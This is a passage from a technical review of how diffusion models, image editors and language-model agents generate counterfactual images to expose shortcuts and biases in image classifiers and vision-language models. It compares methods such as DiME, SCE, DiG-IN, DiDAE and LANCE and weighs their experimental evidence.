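A similar test of brightness was inconclusive because DeGrave's three ways of lightening and darkening the clinical photographs gave considerably different results. The test matters because darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical pairs, which could mean that a classifier gives higher melanoma scores to people with darker skin, or that it responds to dim light or camera exposure. Either could harm patients with dark skin, since many cameras are designed to expose light skin correctly. The preprint presented the finding as an insight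 into why these classifiers do worse on darker skin, but the revised text says that further studies would have to verify the link.

### Which attribute matters most?

DeGrave and colleagues caution against reading the list of common differences as a ranking, with darker pigmentation as the strongest influence on all five classifiers. How often the dermatologists noted an attribute depends on how many of the photographs it applies to, what the generator tends to draw, how sensitive the classifier is to it, and how easily a person can see it.

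The last two can work against each other. If a classifier is very sensitive to tint, the generator may need only a slight shift to reach a score of 0.95, and the dermatologists may miss it. A less sensitive classifier would require a larger, more visible change. A strong influence could therefore rank below a weak one. Pigmentation is favored because nearly all of these lesions have some pigment, and a change in its darkness is easy to draw and see. Lesion size may be at a disadvantage because generators of this design struggle with large changes of shape.

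The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, but DeepDerm responded most strongly to recolouring. The two dermatologists also disagreed about how often attributes changed, although they usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction.

An attribute's presence on the list and the direction of its effect are therefore the more reliable results, while its absence is weak evidence that a classifier ignores it. Ranking the attributes by influence would require changing each one by a comparable amount and measuring the classifier's output, which DeGrave and colleagues did only for tint.

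## How do diffusion models search for the change that alters a classifier's decision?

StylEx and the method from DeGrave and colleagues both train a new generator for each classifier, which takes days or weeks. A diffusion model can learn what realistic pictures look like without a classifier, so a tester can train or download one and reuse it for each classifier. The classifier is used only during the search, when its gradient guides the changes to the picture.

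### Why the gradient alone isn't enough

The gradient of a classifier's score gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the score would rise if that value increased. A straightforward search for a counterfactual explanation uses the gradient to nudge every pixel value toward a different decision, repeating until the decision changes, but the resulting picture usually looks the same as the original.

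An invented example shows why. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose that moving any one of them across its whole range would shift the log-odds of "dog" by only 0.01. Suppose also that every value moves by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction favours "dog". If the effects add up, the total shift is 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9, which raises the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95% without visibly changing the picture.

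This is an adversarial example, and asking for the smallest change makes one more likely, because by most measures of distance a faint speckle is much closer to the original than a redrawn ear. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a condition to the search: the altered picture must belong to M, the set of realistic images. Nobody can define M explicitly, but a diffusion model trained on real pictures approximates it. The model also tends to remove speckle, because speckle looks a lot like noise.

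### A guided search, step by step

Let x be the photograph and y the class the tester wants. A basic version of the search goes like this.

1. Add noise: x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. At α_t = 0.36, for example, the result is 0.6 times the photograph plus 0.8 times the noise. The broad layout survives but the fine detail does not.
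2. Have the diffusion model predict the noise, and subtract the prediction ε̂ to estimate the clean picture: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂)/√α_t.
3. Move x̂ a small step in the direction that increases log f_y(x̂) − λ d(x̂, x), where f_y is the classifier's probability for class y. The first term favours the new class, the second penalises distance from the original, and λ sets the balance between them.
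4. Add back slightly less noise than before and return to step 2, until none is left.

Any speckle that step 3 introduces tends to disappear at the next denoising. A longer snout can remain because it matches what the diffusion model has learned about real animals. Starting with more noise allows larger changes but loses more of the original photograph.

Bender and colleagues describe several such methods. DiME, FastDiME and DVCE add noise to the photograph once and then steer, much as described above. ACE adds fresh noise to the current picture at every iteration and passes the classifier's gradient back through the denoising. This filters out much of the part of the gradient that leads away from realistic images.

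All of these methods face the same problem, which is that the classifier learned from clean photographs. A half-denoised picture is unlike its training data, so the gradient there may have little to do with how the classifier treats real pictures. Training a second classifier on noisy images gives better gradients, but then the search partly explains the second classifier. Using the estimate x̂, as in step 2, takes little computation, but early estimates are blurry and lack details that may matter. The most thorough remedy is to denoise completely, run the classifier on the finished picture, and trace the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes far more computation.

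### Turning the generator's inputs into dials

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) applied the thorough remedy to Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion is a *latent* diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of a picture and then decodes it into pixels. If the sampler adds no randomness along the way, the finished picture depends only on the starting noise z_T, the numerical encoding C_t of the text prompt, and the encoding ∅_t of an empty prompt, which helps strengthen the real prompt's influence. DiG-IN adjusts all three, with separate encodings for each denoising step t, to minimise a loss computed on the finished picture. It leaves Stable Diffusion itself unchanged.

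The encodings can drift away from any actual words, so the search can reach pictures that nobody would have thought to describe. What it looks for depends on the loss. To find pictures on which classifiers f and g disagree about class y, DiG-IN maximises

p_f(y | picture) − p_g(y | picture),

starting from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name.

Augustin and colleagues used this to compare a classifier built on CLIP with a ConvNeXt, a conventional network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The CLIP classifier was not trained on ImageNet's labels and chose the class name that best matched the picture. The search produced images of waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and metal spoons on wooden tables that it classified as "wooden spoon". It also produced the words "space bar" in front of a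 starry background, which CLIP classified as the keyboard key. The ConvNeXt gave these classes almost no probability. CLIP seems to have matched parts of the class names separately, so the fault is more in how it handles text than in a background cue.

The researchers then looked for the same errors in real pictures from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images from the web. They show two pictures for each error, eight in all. CLIP gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.81 on seven of them, while the ConvNeXt never went above 0.18. They found many confirming pictures for bridges and spoons, but few real photographs show a bar in space, and some real waffles fooled the ConvNeXt too. The best evidence comes from ImageNet's validation photographs, because nobody selected them to show the error. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts there "steel arch bridge", though that is only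 7 of 50 pictures.

### Sand, dry grass and jets of water

DiG-IN can also raise or lower the activation of a single neuron. Other researchers had labelled some neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, as responding to something other than the object. Augustin and colleagues started from real photographs of animals, changed the activation of one such neuron, and penalised changes to the animal so that most of the changes would be in the background.

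For a neuron linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand. In one photograph, the classifier's confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more sand and fell to 0.04 without it. For "prairie chicken" the feature was dry grass, and confidence in one photograph rose from 0.87 to 0.97 with more grass and fell to 0.01 without it. The effect was weaker in some other photographs, including one where removing the grass lowered confidence only from 0.99 to 0.64.

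These edits show that the classifier uses the background, but the animal is still in every picture. The researchers therefore tested whether a background feature can produce the class by itself. They started from pictures of other things and strengthened directions in the last layer that they had linked to such features in earlier work. Adding a jet of water raised the "fireboat" score from 0.00 to 0.97 for a picture of a grey whale and from 0.22 to 0.99 for a pirate ship. Changing the surface of the water around an alligator raised the "great white shark" score from 0.09 to 0.41, although nothing resembling a shark appeared.

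The sand, grass and water jets were therefore suspected shortcuts before the search began, and DiG-IN confirmed them by intervention. DiG-IN discovered the CLIP errors itself.

### When realism gets in the way

DiG-IN's third use is to turn a real photograph into an image of another class. It finds the inputs from which Stable Diffusion can rebuild the photograph, replaces the old class name in the prompt with the new one, and then adjusts the inputs to raise the classifier's confidence in the new class. A segmentation model marks the object, and the loss penalises changes outside it.

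Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with DVCE, a method some of them had published in 2022. DVCE needs an extra classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, because the gradients of such classifiers follow visible features more closely. Thirty volunteers each rated up to 30 randomly chosen examples. They found 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and preferred DiG-IN's picture 59.5% of the time and DVCE's 18.1%.

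The study measured how the pictures look, not how well they explain the classifier. If a classifier recognised foxes by the snow behind them, this version of DiG-IN would tend to leave the snow unchanged, because its loss penalises background changes. Changing the prompt also adds features of the new class to the picture before the classifier has any influence, so an edited fox may partly show what Stable Diffusion associates with the word "fox".

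Bender and colleagues make a similar point in general terms. In their view, an ugly picture that exposes what the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. They adapt three criteria that Swartout and Moore had proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems:

- *Fidelity*: the change is plausible, and the classifier responds to it robustly. Staying among realistic images does not guarantee this, since a classifier's output can have small irregularities there too, as Zaher and colleagues showed for GANs.
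- *Understandability*: only a few meaningful features change. One clearly altered mouth is easier to read than faint changes all over the face, even if the faint changes are smaller in total.
- *Sufficiency*: several counterfactuals for the same picture show different features that the classifier uses.

The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) replaces the classifier with an imitation trained to have smoother gradients, restores regions of the original photograph after each step, and stops later counterfactuals from reusing earlier changes. It still uses the original classifier to check whether the decision has flipped.

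### A test with a planted copyright tag

Bender and colleagues tested which of four methods would expose a known shortcut. They added a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of celebrity photographs so that the mark correlated with smiling. They then trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to detect smiles in these photographs and applied each method to it.

A flip counted as non-adversarial if it also changed the decision of a second network, trained from different starting weights to imitate the classifier. The last column of the table gives the *gain*, the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining using the counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues measured it on photographs in which the tag no longer correlated with smiling. A simulated user with access to the right answers determined how to correct the training data.

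| Method | Photographs that flipped the classifier | Flips that were non-adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.25% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |

Only about 11% of all DiME's attempts flipped both the classifier's decision and the second network's, although its score in the first column is nearly as good as SCE's. With a vision transformer, a larger classifier of a different design, SCE's gain fell to 30.9%. ACE's was 16.0%, and those of the other two methods were close to zero.

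Bender and colleagues also removed parts of SCE one at a time on Square, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on the brightness of a small square but the brightness of the background usually matches it. Without the diffusion model, the gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Without the smoothing, SCE flipped the classifier's decision on only 2% of the pictures and the gain was zero, so a realistic generator was necessary here but not enough on its own.

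### True and false counterfactuals

A flipped decision can indicate that a classifier uses the intended feature or that it relies on a shortcut. Suppose a smile detector's output changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" after an image is altered. If the face now smiles, Delzer and Bender call the altered image a *true* counterfactual. If the mouth is unchanged and only a watermark has become more opaque, they call it a *false* counterfactual. The term is slightly misleading, since the false counterfactuals are the ones that reveal the shortcut.

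Their reproducibility study uses this distinction to repair classifiers. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher judges whether each counterfactual really belongs to the new class. The teacher can be a human expert or a model known to be free of the shortcut. CFKD discards the true counterfactuals and adds the false ones to the training set with their original label, so that the classifier sees faces with an opaque watermark and no smile. The share of true counterfactuals should then rise with each round, so the tester can measure progress even when all the available data contain the shortcut.

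Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods under deliberately harsh conditions. For four of their five datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each, the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time, leaving only 8 training images and 2 validation images for each combination that broke the pattern. Accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so the validation set was almost useless for choosing between models. The fifth dataset, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a naturally occurring shortcut. Follicle size tends to go with maturity but is not a valid sign of it.

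CFKD, using counterfactuals generated by SCE, improved generalisation more consistently than the four other methods. Those methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, and an automatic labelling tool struggled when the exceptions were so rare. The result is encouraging evidence that counterfactuals carry usable information about shortcuts. But CFKD depends on a teacher who can recognise a false counterfactual, and Bender had helped to devise both CFKD and SCE.

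### Searching without gradients

SCE takes about 50 seconds per counterfactual on a powerful graphics card. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced a much faster method, DiDAE, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended it in October. DiDAE relies on a *foundation model*, a network such as CLIP that is trained on a very broad collection of images and reused by other systems.

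The foundation model converts a picture into a list of numbers, z. A dictionary supplies directions in that space, each ideally corresponding to one visible feature, and the picture has a coefficient c for each direction v. DiDAE changes one coefficient to c′, the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation pictures:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)v.

This gradient-free procedure then uses a diffusion model to generate the image for z′, reusing information from the original image to keep its pose and layout.

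DiDAE fits a linear formula, P(z) = w·z + b, to approximate the classifier's outputs. Changing the coefficient along direction v from c to c′ should flip the decision if |c′ − c| is at least |P(z)/(w·v)|. For example, if P(z) is 3 and w·v is 0.5, the coefficient has to move by 6. If the validation pictures limit the move to 4, DiDAE can skip that edit. It generates pictures for the edits that look promising and runs the real classifier on them. A flip counts as verified only if applying the foundation model to the new picture shows that the intended coefficient moved in the right direction.

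Many predicted flips can fail this check. In one test, the October team trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on data filtered so that water jets identified the class. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 flips predicted by the linear formula, of which 92 passed verification. Another direction, which an automatic tool named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 passed.

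The method also produced a new finding about a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars, trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The classifier responded to a view along receding rail tracks, with 40 verified flips. This finding is less certain than the one about water jets, because many of the edits redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails. The practical effect also looks small, since the classifier misclassified only 1 of 17 passenger cars and 1 of 28 freight cars in test photographs with tracks.

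### How do the fast and slow methods compare?

The October study tested six methods on three datasets with known shortcuts. On Square, the background matched the label 98% of the time. On celebrity photographs labelled by blond hair, the shortcut was the person's sex, also at 98%. On tissue slides labelled by the presence of a tumour, it was the hospital, which matched perfectly. The table gives the gain for five of the methods, measured on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. DAE, a diffusion autoencoder, is also fast but moves every picture in a single direction, straight towards the classifier's decision boundary. (The sixth method, ACE, had a lower gain than SCE on all three datasets.)

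| Method | Follows gradients | Square | Blond hair | Tumour | Counterfactuals per second, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | No | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 14.3 |
| SCE | Yes | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | Yes | 66.3% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.5 |
| DiME | Yes | 69.1% | 16.0% | −3.9% | 0.02 |
| DAE | No | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.6 |

DiDAE's lead on tumours is uncertain because its result varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE ran only once. SCE does best on Square, where the two features occupy separate parts of the image and restoring regions of the original works well. Hair colour and sex overlap much more, which suits a method that edits features rather than regions.

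The weaker methods' scores also depend heavily on the set-up. DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the 2025 paper, 0.0% in Bender and Morik's and 69.1% in October, while SCE's stayed between 88.8% and 93.4%. Bender is an author of all these comparisons, and none includes DiG-IN.

The October paper gives another reason for caution about the 2025 criteria. A pattern that fools every network trained on the same data would also fool the second network, so it would pass as non-adversarial. SCE sometimes changed both networks' decisions by painting masks and textures onto faces, which looked nothing like a change of hair colour. Such patterns are less likely to raise the gain, since the classifier learns nothing useful from them, but the gain depends on the teacher. The team suggests a blinded study in which people judge unselected pictures from every method.

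### What a tester needs

ACE, DiME, FastDiME, DVCE and DiG-IN need the classifier's gradients, so they can't examine a commercial service that returns only a label or a score. SCE takes its gradients from the imitation, so it needs only outputs from the original classifier, as does DiDAE. Both could in principle examine such a service if the tester can collect enough outputs to train the imitation or fit the linear formula. Testers can also do without the classifier's gradients by directing edits with text or, for an attribute as simple as tint, by recolouring images without a generator, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

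Diffusion methods also need a generator that suits the images. Every method in the October comparison used a generator trained on the relevant dataset, and for the tissue slides the team adapted a model already specialised for such images. A general model such as Stable Diffusion saves this work for everyday photographs, but it does not cover every subject. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn one spaniel into another breed, the Clumber, Stable Diffusion did not associate the name with a dog and generated a person.

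## What happens when a language model chooses the edits?

When a classifier's gradient guides the edit, someone has to inspect the finished picture to work out what changed. A language model can instead name the change before the edit is made, such as turning green leaves orange. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to automate testing. Its language model, rather than a tester, picks the attribute to change, without seeing the classifier's answers.

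### One photograph through the pipeline

Suppose the photograph comes from ImageNet and has the label "howler monkey".

1. A captioning model describes it as a black monkey sitting on top of a tree with green leaves.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption. Here the leaves become orange.
3. A text-similarity filter discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the label, because the edit might then replace the monkey itself. It also discards changes that hardly alter the meaning.
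4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption.
5. CLIP checks that the pictures differ in the same way as the captions, and that the new picture fits the new caption better than the old one.
6. The classifier runs on both pictures. In this case its answer changed from "howler monkey", with 98% confidence, to "gorilla", with 75%.

The language model can change the caption's subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the domain, for instance from a photograph to a painting. Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5. They checked 500 of its edits by hand and found that 89% changed the kind of element they had asked for.

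### Finding the noise behind a real photograph

Editing the photograph is the hardest step, because changing one word of a prompt can make Stable Diffusion produce a completely different picture. The first part of the solution is *inversion*, which finds starting noise that the model would turn back into the photograph.

This is possible because the sampler can run without adding randomness. As in the guided search, each step uses the predicted noise ε̂ to estimate the clean picture, here in compressed form and called ẑ_0. It then adds the same predicted noise back at a slightly lower level, which gives the next picture, z_{t−1} (α_t again falls towards 0 as the noise level t rises):

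z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

Inversion starts from the photograph and applies the same formula repeatedly, moving to the next higher noise level each time, until almost only noise is left. The result is approximate because the correct prediction at each step depends on the noisier picture, which hasn't been computed yet. But predictions at neighbouring levels are similar, so each error is small.

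The errors grow when the model has to follow a caption closely. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the caption and once with an empty caption, then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_empty + w(ε_caption − ε_empty), with w well above 1.

Prabhu and colleagues therefore used *null-text inversion*. This method inverts the photograph with w set low and records the path. It then denoises with w at its usual high value, adjusting the encoding of the empty caption at each step to stay on that path. DiG-IN adjusts the same encodings to change a classifier's output, while null-text inversion adjusts them only to rebuild the photograph.

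The second part, *prompt-to-prompt editing*, preserves the layout. For each word of the caption, Stable Diffusion computes an attention map showing which parts of the picture that word influences. The editor saves these maps while denoising with the old caption, then reuses them for some of the denoising steps with the new caption. The orange leaves then appear where the green ones were, and the monkey stays in place.

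Another set of maps records how parts of the picture relate to each other. Reusing these maps for more steps preserves more of the photograph, but a new background requires changing more of the picture than a new colour does. LANCE tries several settings for each edit and uses the CLIP check to choose among them.

### What the classifiers got wrong

Prabhu and colleagues used 15 ImageNet classes, such as "dog sled" and "hockey puck", for which classifiers were known to rely heavily on context. They obtained 781 edited images from 750 photographs. The table gives the share of pictures for which each classifier's top answer was correct.

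| Classifier | Original | Rebuilt, no edit | Random word changed | Language model's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Changing the background had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence in the correct label, followed by changing the domain. This ranking partly reflects the size of the edits, since a new background alters much more of the picture than a new adjective. Human raters judged background edits the least successful, sometimes because the editor had changed the wrong region.

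Prabhu and colleagues looked for class-specific dependences by grouping similar word changes and averaging their effects on ResNet-50. Changing the colour of the surroundings shifted the model's confidence in "howler monkey" by 40 percentage points on average. Changing a car to a bus shifted its confidence in "seat belt" by 31 points, and turning photographs into paintings shifted its confidence in "sunglasses" by 18. When they applied the painting edit to all 15 classes, accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player".

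When schnauzers replaced the huskies in one photograph of a dog sled, ResNet-50's top prediction changed from "dog sled" (53%) to "standard schnauzer" (80%). The breed has nothing to do with whether a sled is present, but "standard schnauzer" is also a correct label for the new picture. An ImageNet classifier divides its confidence among all the labels, including many dog breeds, so recognising the schnauzers well would by itself lower the score for "dog sled".

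The seat-belt result is harder to interpret. Prabhu and colleagues describe the change of vehicle as barely perceptible, so the classifier may be responding to the bus or to some trace of the editing.

### Could the editing itself have caused the drop?

The rebuilt photographs are the main control. Accuracy on them was within 0.4 percentage points of the original, so inversion does almost no harm. But rebuilt photographs follow the recorded path, so this control can't detect damage that occurs only when the process leaves that path, as it must to make an edit.

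The random-word edits go through the same editor, and they account for over half of the drop for ViT-B and about three quarters of it for CLIP. They lower ResNet-50's score by only one point and don't lower ConvNeXt's. A random word can also change something the classifier uses, so these figures don't isolate editing damage either. CLIP's result is also harder to interpret because CLIP helped select the pictures.

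Fifteen volunteers rated 50 of the edited pictures. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for making the requested edit and 4.5 for changing nothing else. They judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the pictures.

Wrong labels in the other 5% could explain much of ConvNeXt's drop in accuracy. One edit turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar, so a classifier that stopped answering "space bar" would be right but marked wrong. If ConvNeXt lost every correct answer on such pictures, its accuracy would fall by about 4.3 points (5% of 85.4%), close to the measured drop of 4.2. This is a worst case based on a small sample.

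The two collections behind the accuracy figures also have different mixes of classes. The original has 50 photographs of each class, while the edited one has 125 of swimming caps and 14 of space bars. Edited swimming caps were among the hardest pictures for the classifiers, so their large share may lower the average accuracy. The class-level results don't have this problem because they compare each photograph with its own edited version.

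Some edits were entangled. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles, and changing "people" to "athletes" also changed their apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues inspected all the pictures for such problems and removed eight.

### Giving the language model the results

LANCE's language model writes its edits without learning from earlier ones. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run the whole investigation. Their agent, SAIA, proposes an attribute the classifier may rely on, edits or generates pictures to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts another round.

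Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 *positive controls*, systems built to depend on a known attribute. Each combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the score when, for example, a bird was not on a beach. When the dependence was strong, a language-model judge chose SAIA's description over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When a system required two attributes together, SAIA found both in 80% of cases, but it found both in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one.

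SAIA also found that CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The final check used pictures generated without a source photograph, so the pictures could differ in more than the named attribute.

In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave the language model a narrower role. An algorithm compares a photograph with a similar one from another class and lists objects to add, remove or replace. The language model is given the photograph and chooses the order of the edits, which continue until the classifier's answer changes. On driving scenes, the edits changed the answer for 84.8% to 88.9% of pictures with two conventional networks, but image quality fell as the edits accumulated. Spanos and colleagues warn that when a generator adds a blob resembling a bus, the classifier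 may be reacting to the altered pixels rather than to a bus.

### Changing only the face

A *vision-language model* takes pictures and text as input and answers in words. Researchers now often test these models with editors that accept a photograph and a written instruction, so the researchers don't have to invert the photograph themselves.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, collected 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to turn each into ten versions, covering five racial groups and two genders, and instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, expression and background. They compared only edited versions with each other, so any trace that the editor leaves equally on every version cancels out, as with DeGrave and colleagues' pairs.

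In one task, models saw two versions of the same photograph and had to say which person probably earned more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL generally chose the man. In 79% of the 45 possible pairings of groups, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable asking for directions, the models favoured women, and Gemini was that consistent in only 3% of pairings.

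These answers are weak evidence of how the models would treat applicants, because the prompt asked the models to approximate how people might judge others, even if those judgments were stereotypes. A model that had learned the stereotypes but never used them to assess applicants could give the same answers.

In another task, closer to a real decision, the model read a short biography and recommended a salary, and only the face changed between versions. The recommendations still shifted, most strongly for chief executives, but the size and direction of the gaps varied by model and occupation.

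Chen and colleagues found that the edits produced an average change of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the pictures they checked. The expression differed from the most common one for that photograph in 12.1% of the versions, but removing these versions barely changed the pattern of answers about approaching people.

A new face can also fail to match the unchanged body. In a multiple-choice salary task, the gender gap was 12.9% overall and 11.2% when the edited gender matched the source photograph. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatch is not the main cause of the gap. But in the matched images, the men all come from photographs of men and the women from photographs of women, so their clothes and settings can differ, which the editing was meant to prevent.

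Editing instructions can add attributes. *GeoBiaset* (2026) tests whether the people in a scene affect a model's guess about where the photograph was taken. It uses 28 versions of each scene, but its editing prompt also specifies a "pretty" person, and the background may vary between versions.

### Editing the evidence a model cites

A tester can take the attributes to edit from the model's own explanations instead of choosing them in advance. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on questions about 300 photographs and had them explain their answers. A language model picked out the visual evidence cited in each explanation, and an image editor changed that evidence in the photograph. For example, one model identified a racket and cited its strings as evidence. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer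 and still cited the strings.

A model can be right to keep its answer after an edit, since a car without headlights is still recognisable by its wheels. A language-model judge therefore decided whether both the new answer and the new explanation fitted the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60% of the time and the other five models 44% to 57%. Answers were usually more consistent than explanations. Some of these failures may be errors of perception rather than evidence of a shortcut.

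Replacing the editor changed Gemini's score by about one point, but replacing the language model that picked the evidence and judged the answers lowered it by six to eight points. An automatic check rejected edits that changed too little of the target or more than 30% of the pixels outside it. Two people agreed with the check's verdicts 90% and 95% of the time, but the 30% limit is still generous for a test meant to change one thing.

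### How often do current editors fail?

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions for the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, and people reviewed the results. The reviewers accepted only about 40% of the edits overall, and about 30% of those that gave a familiar object an unusual attribute. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen-Image-3.0 succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 edits, or 86.6%. The difference may reflect different standards as well as better editing.

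Rejecting bad edits makes the remaining ones more reliable, but it also favours attributes that the editor can draw easily. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that its rejection rates are consistent with generators being biased toward familiar attributes and arrangements. Unusual combinations, which are often the most informative about shortcuts, may therefore be the hardest to test.

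Zhou and colleagues used the accepted pictures to test whether models report a missing object when something it usually appears with is present, such as a ball in a baseball glove. The models averaged 57.8% accuracy on direct questions but 31.6% on questions that contrasted the missing object, such as wheels, with something absurd, such as chicken wings. Much of the measured failure therefore depends on how the question is worded.

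Erasing an object can also leave clues. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) erased objects with an inpainting model, which fills in a masked area. A detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 pictures, and a leftover shadow could lead a model to answer "yes" without relying on context. As a control, the study also made placebo edits that repainted a patch of background of similar size. These moved the log-odds of two small models' answers by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object. Starting from a probability of 50%, a shift of 0.4 leads to about 60% and a shift of 2.8 to about 94%. The editing alone therefore had a measurable effect, but one far too small to explain the response to the missing object.

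## Can useful test images be generated from a text description alone?

A tester who generates images from text alone can ask for almost any combination, such as a bench in a swimming pool or a backpack made of leather. Photographing such things is slow. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *ImageNet-D* that ObjectNet, an earlier collection of real objects in controlled settings, needed 5,982 workers.

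An image generated from text alone has no trusted label, because the label is just a word in the prompt and the generator may have drawn something else. It also has no original photograph to compare with. The prompts "a plate" and "a plate in the grass" generally produce two different plates, so a lower score on the second image could come from a difference other than the grass.

### A new word for each class

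In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass". A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised the plate in only 2% of the resulting images. But the generated plates were almost always empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the grass alone may not explain the low accuracy.

Their remedy was *textual inversion*. Like DiG-IN, it leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt, but it looks for a list of numbers, v, that works like an invented word for whatever a set of pictures has in common. It adds noise ε to the training photographs of one class and adjusts v to minimise the average of

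‖ε − ε̂(x_t, v)‖²,

where x_t is the noisy photograph and ε̂ is the model's prediction of the noise when the prompt is "a photo of a" followed by the invented word. Vendrow and colleagues learned 1,000 such words, one for each ImageNet class, and called the result ImageNet*.

When the prompts used the invented word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in grass and 6% on empty plates. The team also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, and missing food was again the problem. The classifier apparently relies on food to recognise plates, a real shortcut that the plain prompt had made look like a problem with grass.

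For a broader test, the researchers generated 50,000 images covering 23 changes, with prompts such as "a photo of a [word] in the snow". They then used CLIP to filter the images twice. The first filter kept images that matched their class name better than the worst-matching fifth of real ImageNet photographs. The second checked for the requested change, using a threshold the researchers set by eye. The share of images that passed both filters ranged from 89.9% for bright sunlight to 29.9% for "a person and a [word]".

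The researchers set the first filter's threshold so that about 80% of real photographs would pass. Of the images generated with no change requested, 92.6% passed. The generated objects therefore seem more typical of their class than real ones, at least by CLIP's measure.

Crowd workers found the requested object and change more often in ImageNet* images than in images from Bing, and filtering improved both results. Vendrow and colleagues report how often workers selected the images, which is not exactly the same as how often the labels were wrong.

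They also found that changes with similar average effects can affect individual models differently. Water and studio lighting lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but models that did better on ordinary images also tended to do better on the water images. This relationship was much weaker for studio lighting.

### What filtering does to the score

A classifier's score on generated images can be misleading with or without a filter. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 generated images, 100 show the wrong object, and the classifier correctly labels 720 of the other 900, or 80%. If it never gives the prompt's label to the wrong objects, its score on the unfiltered set is 72%. If a filter then removes 90 of the wrong images but also 324 good ones, including 120 of the 180 that the classifier mislabeled, the score rises to 516 out of 586, or 88%.

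In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) labelled generated images by hand to test how well filters remove the bad ones. A filter based on CLIP's text matching removed 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which also compares each image with its unaltered version, removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. For a ResNet-50, the measured drop in accuracy was too large without filtering and too small with the CLIP filter.

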